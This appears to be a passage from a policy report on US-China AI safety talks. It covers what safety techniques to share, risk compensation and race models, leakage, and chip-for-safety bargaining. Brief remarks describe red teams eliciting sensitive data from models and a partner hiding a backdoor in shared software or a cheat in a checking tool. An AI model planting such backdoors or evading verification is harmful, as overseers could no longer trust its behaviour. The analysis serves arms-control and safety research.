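Many safety techniques also make a model more capable, so Sheehan needs a rule for what to share. His example is a technique that would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, which he says Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt. McGuire's estimates suggest how little this would reduce the American lead. He wrote in May 2026 that AI models were doubling in capability every four months and that China was eight months behind. At that rate, a 2% gain is worth about three and a half days of progress. China would need about 70 such techniques to close the gap, even if American laboratories gained nothing from them.

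Sheehan's percentages are only illustrative, and nobody can measure safety and capability this precisely. He also acknowledges that some tests for dangerous abilities are dual use. Singer would therefore limit the exchange. The two sides could discuss how to organise red teams, the testers who try to make a model misbehave, but should not reveal how they get models to disclose sensitive data or share specialised biological knowledge. Singer wants the US government to consult American developers so that officials don't accidentally give away secrets.

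Even a good exchange rate between safety and capability leaves out how safety affects adoption. RAND argues that more robust and controllable AI would be more likely to be adopted for strategically important uses. An army that distrusts a model will hesitate to put it in a command system, so it might value the 25% gain in safety much more than the 2% gain in capability.

### What to keep off the agenda

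The Brookings proposal turns Sheehan's idea into an agenda. Technical experts from both governments would meet regularly to discuss a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, help with building biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cause catastrophic harm to infrastructure. They would not bargain over export controls, access to American models or China's policy of releasing models that anyone can download. MacCarthy and Schonander also say that Washington should not use safety talks to hold back Chinese AI.

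That last condition addresses a Chinese concern. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain the country's technological rise. Thorbecke concludes that governments must keep the talks separate from economic competition, and should not offer tariff truces or access to chips in exchange for promises about cross-border dangers.

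McGuire also wants to keep chips out of the talks, but he would tighten controls on them. According to Brookings, he holds that even escalating export controls would not "preclude" cooperation on safety. But Paul Triolo, a consultant at the DGA Group, says in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* that a similar strategy proposed by Anthropic would make technical dialogue harder.

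McGuire's separation of safety talks from chip controls is only temporary. He thinks tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to between eighteen and twenty-four, and that China would be more willing to accept limits on its AI if it were that far behind. Negotiators following his proposal would not mention chips, but he expects pressure over chips to produce the eventual agreement.

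### Talks that are supposed to ease the race

Sheehan also separates safety from competition only partly, but in a different way. He wants each side to learn what precautions the other takes because, without that knowledge, leaders "will understandably assume the worst" and race harder. He argues that Americans needn't take Chinese assurances on trust, since a long technical discussion often shows whether the other side has thought seriously about a danger, which helps predict what it will do. Thorbecke similarly hopes that greater visibility will keep the two sides from using suspicion to excuse reckless speed.

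Sheehan wants to stop governments from trading concessions between safety and chips, but he also wants information from the safety talks to influence how fast they race. If this worked, the talks would spill over into the competition and restrain it. His proposal therefore supports the advice to insulate safety talks from competition, but it can work only if the prediction that safety commitments leave competition untouched is false.

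Information can also make a race worse. American officials who learned how few Chinese companies publish their test results might become more afraid of Chinese AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former officials value safety talks for the insight they offer into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese negotiators who suspect this will probably say less, which would make the talks less reassuring.

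### The same officials and the same chips

Bessent denied that the Shenzhen understanding had anything to do with competition and said that the contest for AI supremacy would not affect it, according to The Straits Times. But he also regards the American lead as a defence against Chinese AI, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026) reports that he wants American laboratories to keep that lead, partly through access to the best chips. If the American lead is a safety measure, chip policy is part of safety policy. In May, Domino Theory reports, he had said that the two countries would probably not be having the same discussions if China were as far ahead.

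The two governments also do not keep the subjects apart in practice. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that Bessent's September meetings with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, would cover AI, trade and rare earths together. Two months later, the US Commerce Department issued its rule against renting advanced chips to Chinese companies through data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Bessent, who runs the AI dialogue with China, also heads the Treasury.

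There is a good argument for giving both jobs to senior officials. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* (2026) warns that leaders' support produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can coordinate economic and security interests and authorise action. Experts who discuss only testing may be well insulated but unable to get anything done.

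China has never really accepted that AI safety can be kept separate from the wider rivalry. Guo, its Foreign Ministry spokesman, called the AI dialogue "integral" to a constructive relationship with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Americans have long complained about this. Bill Drexel, quoted by CNAS (2023), said that American diplomats tried to treat climate, space debris and biological risks as common concerns, but felt that China subordinated them to the rivalry. In 2022, China suspended climate talks in a dispute over Taiwan.

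Within days, the November chip rule tested whether safety commitments and competition could be kept separate. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule ran counter to the leaders' understandings, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Xi still met Trump, and Bessent returned with the understanding on military AI. So a serious dispute over chips did not prevent a promise that required little. An exchange of testing methods, which requires some openness from both sides, might be easier to disrupt.

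The same chips serve both safety work and competition, even if negotiators never mention them. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the new rule sets its threshold by the total computing power a data centre supplies to a company headquartered in China. Power that a Chinese developer rented to test models for dangerous abilities would apparently count towards the threshold just as much as power rented to train a drone's controls.

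Earlier chip sales raised the same difficulty. According to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*, the United States had approved the sale of 879,868 advanced chips to companies with Chinese ties by May 2026, though not all were sold. About 31% were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, commercial firms that the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military.

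A safety commitment is therefore easiest to keep separate from competition when it requires little. The two countries can compare testing methods without affecting companies' business. But Bessent said in May that the talks should keep powerful models away from non-state actors. That is hard to do while companies release such models for anyone to download and modify. Restricting those releases would hurt China's commercial strategy, so Brookings leaves restrictions off the agenda.

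## The case that safety commitments can intensify competition

A safety commitment may still affect competition over chips and weapons when both are kept off the agenda. A government that gives up one weapon may spend the money on another, and a company that trusts its models more may release them sooner. People who make this argument say that rivals undo part of the benefit by competing harder, and in some conditions all of it, but they rarely say that safety commitments do more harm than good.

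Safety commitments could intensify competition in four ways. States may shift their effort to areas the commitments don't cover, or take more risks because each step has become safer. Joint safety work may make a rival more capable. A rival that sees safety as a way to contain it may also hurry to escape that containment. These mechanisms depend on different conditions, not all of which hold between the United States and China.

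### Moving effort to what a promise leaves free

Substitution happens when a commitment rules out one way of gaining an advantage that both states still want. The commitment has to stop work they would otherwise do, or it frees no engineers or money. They also need an alternative that serves much the same purpose and can use the same people and equipment.

The Lima promise on nuclear weapons probably required the two states to give up too little to cause much substitution. The Shenzhen understanding could cause more if both armies followed Bessent's broadest version of it. They would have to give up drone swarms that choose their own targets, and their engineers could turn to software that picks targets and gives an officer two seconds to approve them. This would keep a human involved but might be hardly any safer. If the engineers worked on truck maintenance instead, the world would be much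 safer. Substitution therefore cancels the benefit of a promise only if the permitted work is about as dangerous as the work it replaces.

A government can also plan for substitution. The historian John Maurer argues in *The Forgotten Side of Arms Control* (2018) that throughout the Cold War, American leaders raced in technologies where the United States was strong and sought limits where the Soviet Union was strong. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, for example, banned only land-based missiles, which left both sides free to compete in missiles launched from ships and aircraft.

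*The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) sets out the theory behind this. People who blame wars on arms makers and military lobbies want disarmament. Those who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability, through limits on those weapons. Those who blame aggressive states want advantage, with such states held back and peaceful ones kept ahead. An agreement can provide advantage by setting stricter limits for the rival, or equal limits on something the rival is better at. Maurer takes this aim seriously because a peaceful state with a military lead may deter a war, but most governments believe they are the peaceful one.

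Limits that favour one state also need its rival's agreement. Maurer reports that Soviet leaders rejected early American proposals that would plainly have frozen the American nuclear lead, and became more willing to accept limits once they had roughly caught up. Limits that looked equal worked better. The first rule in *Making Arms Control Competitive Again*, an introduction by the American policy centre NPEC to a later study by Maurer, is that Washington should avoid limiting technologies in which it has a decisive advantage. For AI, that would mean no limits on frontier models while the United States is well ahead, and perhaps limits on cheap drones, which China makes in huge numbers. In 2018 Maurer advised American leaders to consider how to tailor limits on AI, cyber weapons and biotechnology to their advantage.

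Even the prospect of an agreement can give states a reason to compete harder. In *Future European Contributions to Arms Control*, Maurer advises European governments to do so in the short term because he thinks rivals make serious concessions only under pressure. McGuire's plan to lengthen the American lead before seeking limits on Chinese AI follows the same logic. If both sides acted this way, they would speed up whether or not they reached a deal.

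Much of Maurer's evidence is about what American leaders wanted and doesn't show that the treaties changed what either side built. But *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, a history published by the Wilson Center, argues that the first missile agreement, in 1972, spurred the arms race.

### When safer weapons make states bolder

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure has made each step less dangerous. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model it as a race between two states for a new military technology. In each round, a state can wait and learn more, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better, if it has one. The powerful version offers a better chance of winning but a higher risk of disaster. The harm to each state is 1 from a disaster, between 0 and 1 from losing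 the race (an amount called enmity), and 0 from winning.

Making the powerful version safer makes each deployment less likely to end in disaster, but it may also lead a state that was holding back to deploy. In one of the paper's examples, one state is ahead, enmity is 0.3, and deploying the weaker version causes a disaster 5% of the time. If the powerful version causes a disaster more than about 20% of the time, both states can be content to wait while one of them is ahead. If it causes one less than about 17% of the time, both always deploy the most powerful version they have.

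With the paper's other settings, the race has about a 4% chance of ending in disaster when the powerful version causes a disaster in 25% of deployments, and about a 17% chance when it does so in only 16%. So safety researchers could more than quadruple the total risk by cutting the danger of each deployment by more than a third. Further improvements would lower the total risk, because both states would already be deploying everything they could. But even if the powerful version became as safe as the weaker one, the total risk would fall only to about 5%.

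Safer technology lowers total risk when states already deploy the most dangerous version they have, but it can raise total risk when fear of an accident has kept them from doing so.

In the model, reducing enmity never makes a disaster more likely and often makes it less likely. But less hostile states are also more likely to be holding back, so a modest safety improvement is more likely to backfire between them. If the US-China dialogue both improved relations and spread safety techniques, the better relations would make the safety techniques more likely to backfire.

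Which case applies depends on the technology. American and Chinese companies already sell chatbots and coding agents, so fear of accidents is hardly stopping their release. Fully autonomous weapons are closer to the dangerous case. Stafford and colleagues wrote in 2022 that major powers had refrained from fielding them for fear of killing civilians or escalating a crisis by accident. Partial progress on safety might persuade a government that such weapons were good enough to field, even if substantial risks remained. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share their results until they can reduce the danger substantially, and that they could also work on the safety of a less powerful version so that states choose it instead.

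A promise not to use a system in a certain way offers some protection against risk compensation. As long as the two countries keep the Lima promise, more reliable AI won't lead them to hand it the decision to launch nuclear weapons, although it may make the promise harder to keep. The worst combination is probably sharing techniques for making a weapon safer without agreeing on how to use it.

### Gan's three racing companies

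Companies that are already racing may undo only part of a safety gain. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines this with a numerical model of three AI companies. The model covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses them as illustrations, not estimates.

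Each of the three companies, or labs, divides its computing power between research on more capable models, safety research and serving customers. Safety research gets 5%, and the lab chooses how to split the rest between capability research and customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a lab that finishes a year before a rival is 2.5 times as likely as that rival to win it.

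A racing lab will accept one more month of delay only if the delay reduces the cumulative hazard by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of labs (3), and r is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), which reflects a preference for earlier profits. κ (kappa) measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds of winning (0.075 per month), and π is the prize's share of everything at stake (0.5). The first term comes to 0.75% and the second to 7.5%, so the lab wants a reduction of about 8.3% for each month it waits. If one rule bound all three labs, a reduction of 0.25% per month would be enough, because one of them would win the prize however slowly they moved. With these values, racing labs put half their computing power into capability research. A common rule would stretch the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk of catastrophe to about 6%.

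Gan then assumes that safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the labs kept the same pace, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But with less danger to reduce, each lab gains less from delay. The labs raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk at the original speed | Capability research the labs choose | Risk after they respond | Part of the gain they undo |
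|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | |
| 25% higher | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 50% higher | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
| Doubled | 32% | 95% (the maximum) | 44% | 29% |

Under Gan's formula for arrival dates, labs that raise capability research from 50% to 61% shorten the takeoff by only about a month, because extra computing power has diminishing returns.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord asks each company for internal safety controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. It is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding. Because the accord sets no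 limit on speed, each lab in Gan's model still gains as much from getting ahead and races as fast as before.

The audits could still reduce risk if they led companies to do more safety work. Gan finds that if every lab put 25% of its computing power into safety, the labs would put the remaining 75% into capability research and leave nothing for customers. The risk would fall to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%.

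On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched a new personal assistant and other products designed to act more independently (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The company must have planned the launch long before. The accord didn't stop the launch, but there is no sign that it encouraged it either.

### What carries over to states

States resemble Gan's labs in that a catastrophe could hurt both rivals and each may expect a large reward for being first. The US-China promises share the accord's main gap, since none of them limits the speed of development. If the two countries did improve each other's safety research, they would probably use some of the benefit to develop AI faster.

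Gan's figure of a quarter to a third is much less likely to apply to states. The race between states has fewer competitors than Gan's, which makes it less intense. With two labs instead of three, each puts only 11% of its computing power into capability research, and the risk is 53%. But a government may regard losing to a rival power as far worse than a company regards losing a market, which would make the race more intense. If a head start counted for twice as much, the three labs would put 95% of their computing power into capability research, and the risk would be 81%.

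The model also holds safety effort fixed. A real lab or army that came to trust its systems more might both speed up and cut its safety budget, which would undo more of the gain. Neither Trump nor Xi sets a research budget for the whole country. American labs compete with one another as well as with China, so a promise between the two presidents could leave most of the pressure on those labs in place.

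Gan's result on restraint is more encouraging. In the model, when labs are level and one slows a little, its rivals slow too if the prize is large enough, contrary to the common worry that they would speed up to exploit it. With N labs, the prize must be more than N(N − 2) times what a surviving lab is worth without it. For three labs the threshold is 3, but for two it is zero, so any prize is large enough. Two evenly matched states might therefore reciprocate small acts of restraint, even without an agreement. But one side's restraint achieves little by itself. When one of three labs almost stops capability research, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the safety benefit of a common rule. Gan leaves foreign rivals out of this model and covers agreements between countries in a separate paper.

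If the United States and China agreed on pacing, the deliberate slowing of development of the most capable models, their companies might compete harder to sell the models they already had. With almost no capability research, the labs would have about 95% of their computing power for customers, up from 45%. This would intensify commercial competition but would probably be much less dangerous than the development race it replaced.

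### What safety work can give away

Joint safety work can also help a rival directly. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe four risks:

- It may advance AI capabilities everywhere. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, made models more useful as well as safer.
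- It may help the rival more than oneself, which matters most to the country that is ahead.
- It may expose secrets about other things. Experts who want to know whether a model could attack a country's networks may have to describe how those networks work.
- It may allow sabotage, for example if one side hides a backdoor in shared software.

Bucknall and colleagues compare four kinds of joint work. They judge verification research and the writing of shared protocols to be less risky than shared infrastructure and joint evaluations, but do not advise against the riskier two. Writing protocols mostly means recording what both sides already know. Research on verification is mostly a search for ways to confirm claims, and a method for checking how much computing power went into training a model is unlikely to help anyone train a better one. Verification still has dangers, since inspectors in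 a data centre might learn how its security works, and a partner who helps build a checking tool might also build in a way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because a computing cluster built for safety experiments can also train dangerous systems. Evaluations are risky because testers have to get the best possible performance out of a model to learn what it could do. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improves its results on many tasks, which is as useful to a developer as to a tester.

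By these standards, the US-China incident channel is one of the safer projects. Bucknall and colleagues list a common definition of an AI incident among the protocols that countries could write together. Comparing ways to test advanced models before release, as Bessent hopes to do, is riskier, at least if officials discuss the testing techniques themselves and not just general procedures.

Leakage can change the competition only if one side knows something useful that the other would not have learned anyway. That condition is hard to meet in AI because researchers in the two countries already collaborate so much. American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries, according to Bucknall and colleagues, and China has been the largest foreign source of co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017. A few meetings between officials would add little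 to what each side already learns this way, unless they revealed work that companies or intelligence agencies keep secret.

A leak doesn't always make the competition more dangerous. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a state that is hostile enough and not too far behind may gamble on a system it doesn't understand, because it has little other chance of winning. If a leak helps that state catch up, it can compete more carefully, and the total risk falls. If the state is less hostile, or too far behind for gambling to be worthwhile, catching up raises the risk.

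The leader might even share knowledge on purpose. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology. When the rewards for winning are high, the pact prevents a race only for certain gaps between leader and laggard. Bessent would presumably find such a pact hard to accept, since he regards the American lead itself as a protection.

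### Safety as a name for containment

Many Chinese commentators doubt that American talk of safety is really about safety. Xin Qiang, who studies the United States at Fudan University, told Global Times in September 2026 that American policy was shifting, with "containing China taking up more attention" while safety risked being pushed aside. He added that AI governance should not become "a tool to lock in existing technological advantages". Ma Jihua, a technology analyst quoted in the same article, said Chinese progress "will not be constrained by the US".

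Officials have expressed the same concern. Thorbecke notes that Xi called in July for AI to remain under human control but opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and "placing one country's security over that of others". He apparently wants safe AI but distrusts what other governments do in its name.

Global Times is a state newspaper, so the agreement among its experts is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe. But Americans have given those leaders reasons for suspicion. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and has called for slower AI development, said that democracies should slow down only as much as they can without losing their lead over China, according to a Reuters report that Chen cites. The Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded by criticising "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In his advice on AI, the American strategist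 Maurer also openly recommends what Xin fears.

An agreement could also unintentionally preserve the American lead. Gan points out that if all labs follow a common rule equally, their relative positions don't change. If China is behind when both countries slow down by the same amount, it stays behind, even if the rule seems fair to the United States.

Suspicion speeds up the race only if Chinese leaders expect such an agreement and think they can improve their position before it comes. They would then have reason to catch up first, and to make more of their own chips so that Washington could not enforce the deal by cutting off their supply. There is little evidence that safety proposals have had this effect so far. China was already investing heavily in its own chips in 2022, two years before the Lima promise, and American export controls gave it ample reason to continue. Suspicion has probably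 done more to keep commitments small than to make China race harder. It should matter least for promises that favour neither the leader nor the laggard, such as a hotline or human control of nuclear weapons.

### When the world is still safer

The main reply to these arguments is that a safety gain can still make the world safer even if competitors undo part of it. In Gan's example, better safety research leads the labs to race harder and finish about a month sooner, yet the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%. Opposing the research because it speeds up the race would mean choosing the higher risk, so the example supports adding a limit on speed more than giving up the safety work.

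The same reasoning applies to substitution and leakage. A commitment that moves engineers from a very dangerous weapon to a less dangerous one helps, even if they work just as hard. The reasoning also applies to Sheehan's example of a technique that adds much more safety than capability, although an American who fears Chinese power more than Chinese accidents could reasonably refuse to share it.

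Gan's model counts the lost month only through its effect on the risk of catastrophe during the takeoff. Governments might have used that month to negotiate or to prepare for the effects on jobs, but those benefits would have to be very large to outweigh nine percentage points of catastrophe risk.

A safety improvement can increase overall risk if competitors respond by taking more risk than it removed. In an example from Stafford and colleagues, two cautious states decide to deploy a weapon because it has become somewhat safer. Such a net increase in risk is more likely with autonomous weapons than with commercial models, because armies still have reasons to hold those weapons back. Exchanging safety techniques for autonomous weapons would be much less likely to backfire if the two governments first agreed on when not to use the weapons.

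## The case that restraint must be bargained for

Promising to leave a weapon unused, or to slow the development of new models, would require both countries to give up far more than exchanging testing methods would. People who hold the fourth position doubt that either country will make such a promise without getting something in return. They favour linkage, which means making a concession or threat on one issue depend on the other side's conduct on another. The best-known proposal is chips for safety, in which the United States would ease its chip export controls and China would accept AI safety measures. The chip sales would change the commercial and military competition, though they wouldn't strictly count as spillover because the deal itself would require them.

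### Packages, threats and hostages

In a package deal, each side gives way where it cares less, and both end up better off. When one side instead threatens to make things worse on another issue unless it gets its way, a state that gives in ends up worse off than if the issues had never been linked. A state can also suspend a working arrangement to gain leverage in an unrelated quarrel. Arthur Stein's *The Politics of Linkage* (1980) similarly distinguishes mutual linkage from linkage that rests on threats or coercion.

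Putnam (1988) describes a successful package deal from the 1978 Bonn summit. West Germany agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, the United States agreed to stop controlling domestic oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan agreed to aim for 7% growth. The governments carried out almost all of it. Putnam argues that this was because each leader had supporters at home who already wanted what the other governments were asking for. But these countries were allies, and none feared that the others would grow too strong.

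Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, made linkage famous by using it against the Soviet Union. In early 1969 Nixon told his senior officials that cooperation with the Soviets in one area could not last long amid confrontation in others. The administration delayed arms talks for some months, hoping for Soviet help over Vietnam. The Soviets gave little help, and the talks opened that November anyway.

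Congress later made normal trade terms depend on whether the Soviet Union let its citizens emigrate, a link that Kissinger opposed. In January 1975 the Soviet government rejected the trade agreement rather than accept this condition. Jewish emigration fell from almost 35,000 in 1973 to about 13,000 in 1975, though the decline began before the law passed.

Kissinger did better with a weaker partner. In *Entangling Alliances*, Musgrave (2010) recounts how Kissinger and Nixon got Japan to limit its textile exports by linking them to the return of Okinawa, which American forces had occupied since 1945. They refused to pressure Taiwan in the same way, although they had similar leverage there. Musgrave concludes that a president's power to keep issues separate may matter more than the power to link them.

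Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, observed that most well-known attempts at linkage came from countries trying to extend their power from one area into another. They argued that linkage can also work like ordinary trade, allowing agreements that neither issue would support alone. Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, added that bringing in another issue can destroy a possible agreement as well as create one. It also makes the talks more complicated.

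Ernst Haas, who had developed the theory of spillover in Europe, distinguishes tactical from substantive linkage in *Why Collaborate?* (1980). Tactical linkage joins unrelated issues for leverage, while substantive linkage rests on a shared understanding that the issues belong together. Chips and soybeans have only a tactical connection, but chips and pacing have a substantive one because training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips, and a limit on training is hard to check without counting them.

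The theory of issue linkage is better developed than the evidence that it works. Poast (2012), in *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, noted that apart from a few case studies, nobody had shown directly and systematically that linkage makes agreement more likely. The research Musgrave surveys has mixed results. For example, linking issues in trade organisations helped to open agricultural markets, but little evidence suggests that creditors get governments to repay their debts by threatening their trade.

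### A deal in numbers

Suppose that an inspection of Chinese AI data centres benefits the United States by 4 and harms China by 1, mostly through lost secrecy. Access to American chips benefits China by 3 and harms the United States by 2. These numbers are hypothetical, and each is measured against a baseline of zero for no deal.

| What the two sides agree | United States | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
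| Inspection alone | +4 | −1 | China refuses |
| Chip access alone | −2 | +3 | The United States refuses |
| Both | +2 | +2 | Both accept |
| Both, if chip access costs the United States 5 | −1 | +2 | The United States refuses |
| Inspection and half the chips, at that higher cost | +1.5 | +0.5 | Both accept |

When the United States loses 5 from chip access, the full package fails, but a smaller one can still work. If losses and benefits are proportional to the number of chips, both sides gain from any deal that includes between a third and four-fifths of them.

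China could also add something else to the package, such as a purchase of American soybeans. The failed package still produces a combined gain of 1, so a purchase that lowered China's payoff by 1.5 and raised the United States' by 1.5 would leave each side 0.5 ahead. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy (NCAFP, 2026) summed up Trump's likely wishes before the May summit as beef, Boeing and beans, and China's agenda as trade, technology and Taiwan, so there was plenty to add. But with soybeans and inspections in the same deal, a dispute over soybeans could end the inspections.

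Both states would accept the package even if China's gain from the chips equalled the United States' loss, as long as that amount was between 1 and 4. The combined gain comes from the inspection, and the chips give China a share of it.

The example also illustrates the best argument against bargaining. If the inspection were actually worth 1 to China, because its leaders also feared AI accidents, they would accept it without getting chips in return. But they would gain more by pretending it was a sacrifice, because they would then get the chips as well and come out 4 ahead instead of 1. The United States would come out 2 ahead instead of 4. A standing offer of chips for safety therefore gives China a reason to hold back safety work it would otherwise do for its own benefit. This is probably a more serious problem than the half-hearted safety work that Sheehan fears.

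### What the chips are worth

Americans disagree about how much the United States would lose by easing chip export controls in exchange for safety commitments, and about how much safety it would gain. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations favours considering such a trade. According to Domino Theory, he called the controls "an act of aggression" and pointed out that they had not stopped China from building powerful AI, which suggests that the United States would lose little by easing them. Anthropic thinks the loss would be large, and argued in a policy memo that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush their releases and both governments would hesitate to regulate. If that is right, easing the controls could undo much of the safety gained from the commitments.

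How much China values American chips is just as uncertain. The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025) asserts that China doesn't want the chips the Trump administration agreed to sell. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* describes Chinese developers as starved of chips and puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. Both could be partly true, since a government that wants its companies to buy Chinese chips may turn down American ones that the companies want.

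Investors seem to think advanced chips matter. Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution* reports that Hong Kong's main technology index fell 13% in two weeks around the time the United States moved to stop Chinese laboratories renting such chips abroad. Alibaba, which had rented computing power abroad, led the fall. A scandal at Nvidia may also have frightened investors.

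The United States has meanwhile been trading chip access for things other than safety. *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026) describes an August 2025 deal that let Nvidia and AMD resume some sales to China in return for 15% of the revenue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* notes that by the May summit the United States had eased some chip controls, while China had suspended its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November 2026. If Washington trades chip access for money or minerals, it has less left to offer in exchange for safety commitments.

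### Chips that have already arrived

The order of delivery matters because the United States can't easily recall chips that are already in Chinese data centres, while China can end inspections at any time. If the first package runs for four years, the United States gains 1 from each year of inspections and China loses 0.25. If the United States delivers all the chips at the start and China stops the inspections after a year, the United States ends up 1 worse off than with no deal. China ends up 2.75 better off, compared with 2 if it had kept its word.

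If the United States delivers a quarter of the chips each year, each side gains 0.5 a year, and China would lose the remaining chips by ending the inspections. China has a similar worry about going first, because inspectors can't give back what they have learned.

Chips also wear out or become obsolete. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would make approval the default for chip sales among its members but not for sales of the machines that make chips. The stated reason is that chips typically last only a few years, so a sale affects a country's AI development for a fairly short time. A country that buys chips will soon need more, but if it buys the machines it may eventually be able to make its own chips without a supplier.

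Rented computing power would suit a bargain even better, because the supplier can switch it off. But the American rule of November 2026 aims to block this access, so Washington would first have to allow it again.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a standing arrangement along these lines, called the Secure Chips Agreement. It is inspired mainly by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states gave up nuclear weapons and kept access to civilian nuclear technology. States that gave verifiable assurances would get state-of-the-art AI chips, which are hard to stockpile and make up less than 1% of all high-end chips. According to the paper, China might see the agreement as antagonistic but would at least have a way to get the restrictions loosened.

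### Threatening to throttle China

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib put more weight on threats. In March 2025, they argued in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that China's recent advances made collaboration the rational choice for the United States. They still want a joint deal but now think it needs pressure. After the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development, Goldstein and Salib wrote in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten throttling to get a deal that binds both countries.

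Under a threat of this kind, China compares the deal with being throttled rather than with having no deal. Suppose throttling would cost China 3 and the United States 1. China would rather accept inspection at a cost of 1 than be throttled, so if it believes the threat, the United States gets its full 4 without giving up any chips. But China would be worse off than if nobody had proposed anything, so it would have a strong reason to look for a way out.

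China can already retaliate by restricting rare earths. An analyst quoted in Domino Theory's *Why the Latest U.S.-China Trade Agreement Might Hold for Now* said that its willingness to do so had balanced American leverage over chips. Kelly and Hirson, in *Can the United States and China Find a New Equilibrium*, likewise attribute the October 2025 trade truce to mutual vulnerability rather than accommodation. If Chinese retaliation added 4 to the United States' losses from carrying out its threat, those losses would total 5, and Chinese leaders might reasonably decide that the United States was bluffing.

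Whether a proposal looks like an offer or a threat also depends on the starting point. The United States already restricts chips, so Washington sees an offer to ease the restrictions as a concession, while Beijing may see it as a demand for something in return for ending a punishment. *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* (2026) cites Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who says that China's nineteenth-century "unequal treaties" have made its officials wary of deals that might lock the country into second-tier status. Goldstein and Salib seem to take that worry seriously, but throttling could easily make it worse.

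Singer, also at Carnegie, rejects outright the idea of trading chips for safety, and says a grand bargain to relax the AI competition is neither realistic nor desirable. He prefers a narrow conversation about extreme risks.

Pressure also has no obvious stopping point. Bessent has suggested that the safety talks are possible only because the United States is ahead, and many in Washington want a longer lead before they would slow down. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people there how far ahead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. This is a problem for the bargaining position, because a lead is useful in a negotiation only if the United States will at some point trade part of it away. If Chinese negotiators think it never will, they have little reason to offer anything.

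The United States may also be able to slow down a little without a deal. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not closely follow American developers. If American laboratories held each model back for six extra months of testing, Chinese laboratories would have to wait about that much longer to learn from it, and the gap might hardly change. But this argument covers only American restraint, which would not give anyone access to Chinese data centres or limit what either military builds.

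### What China asked for in Geneva

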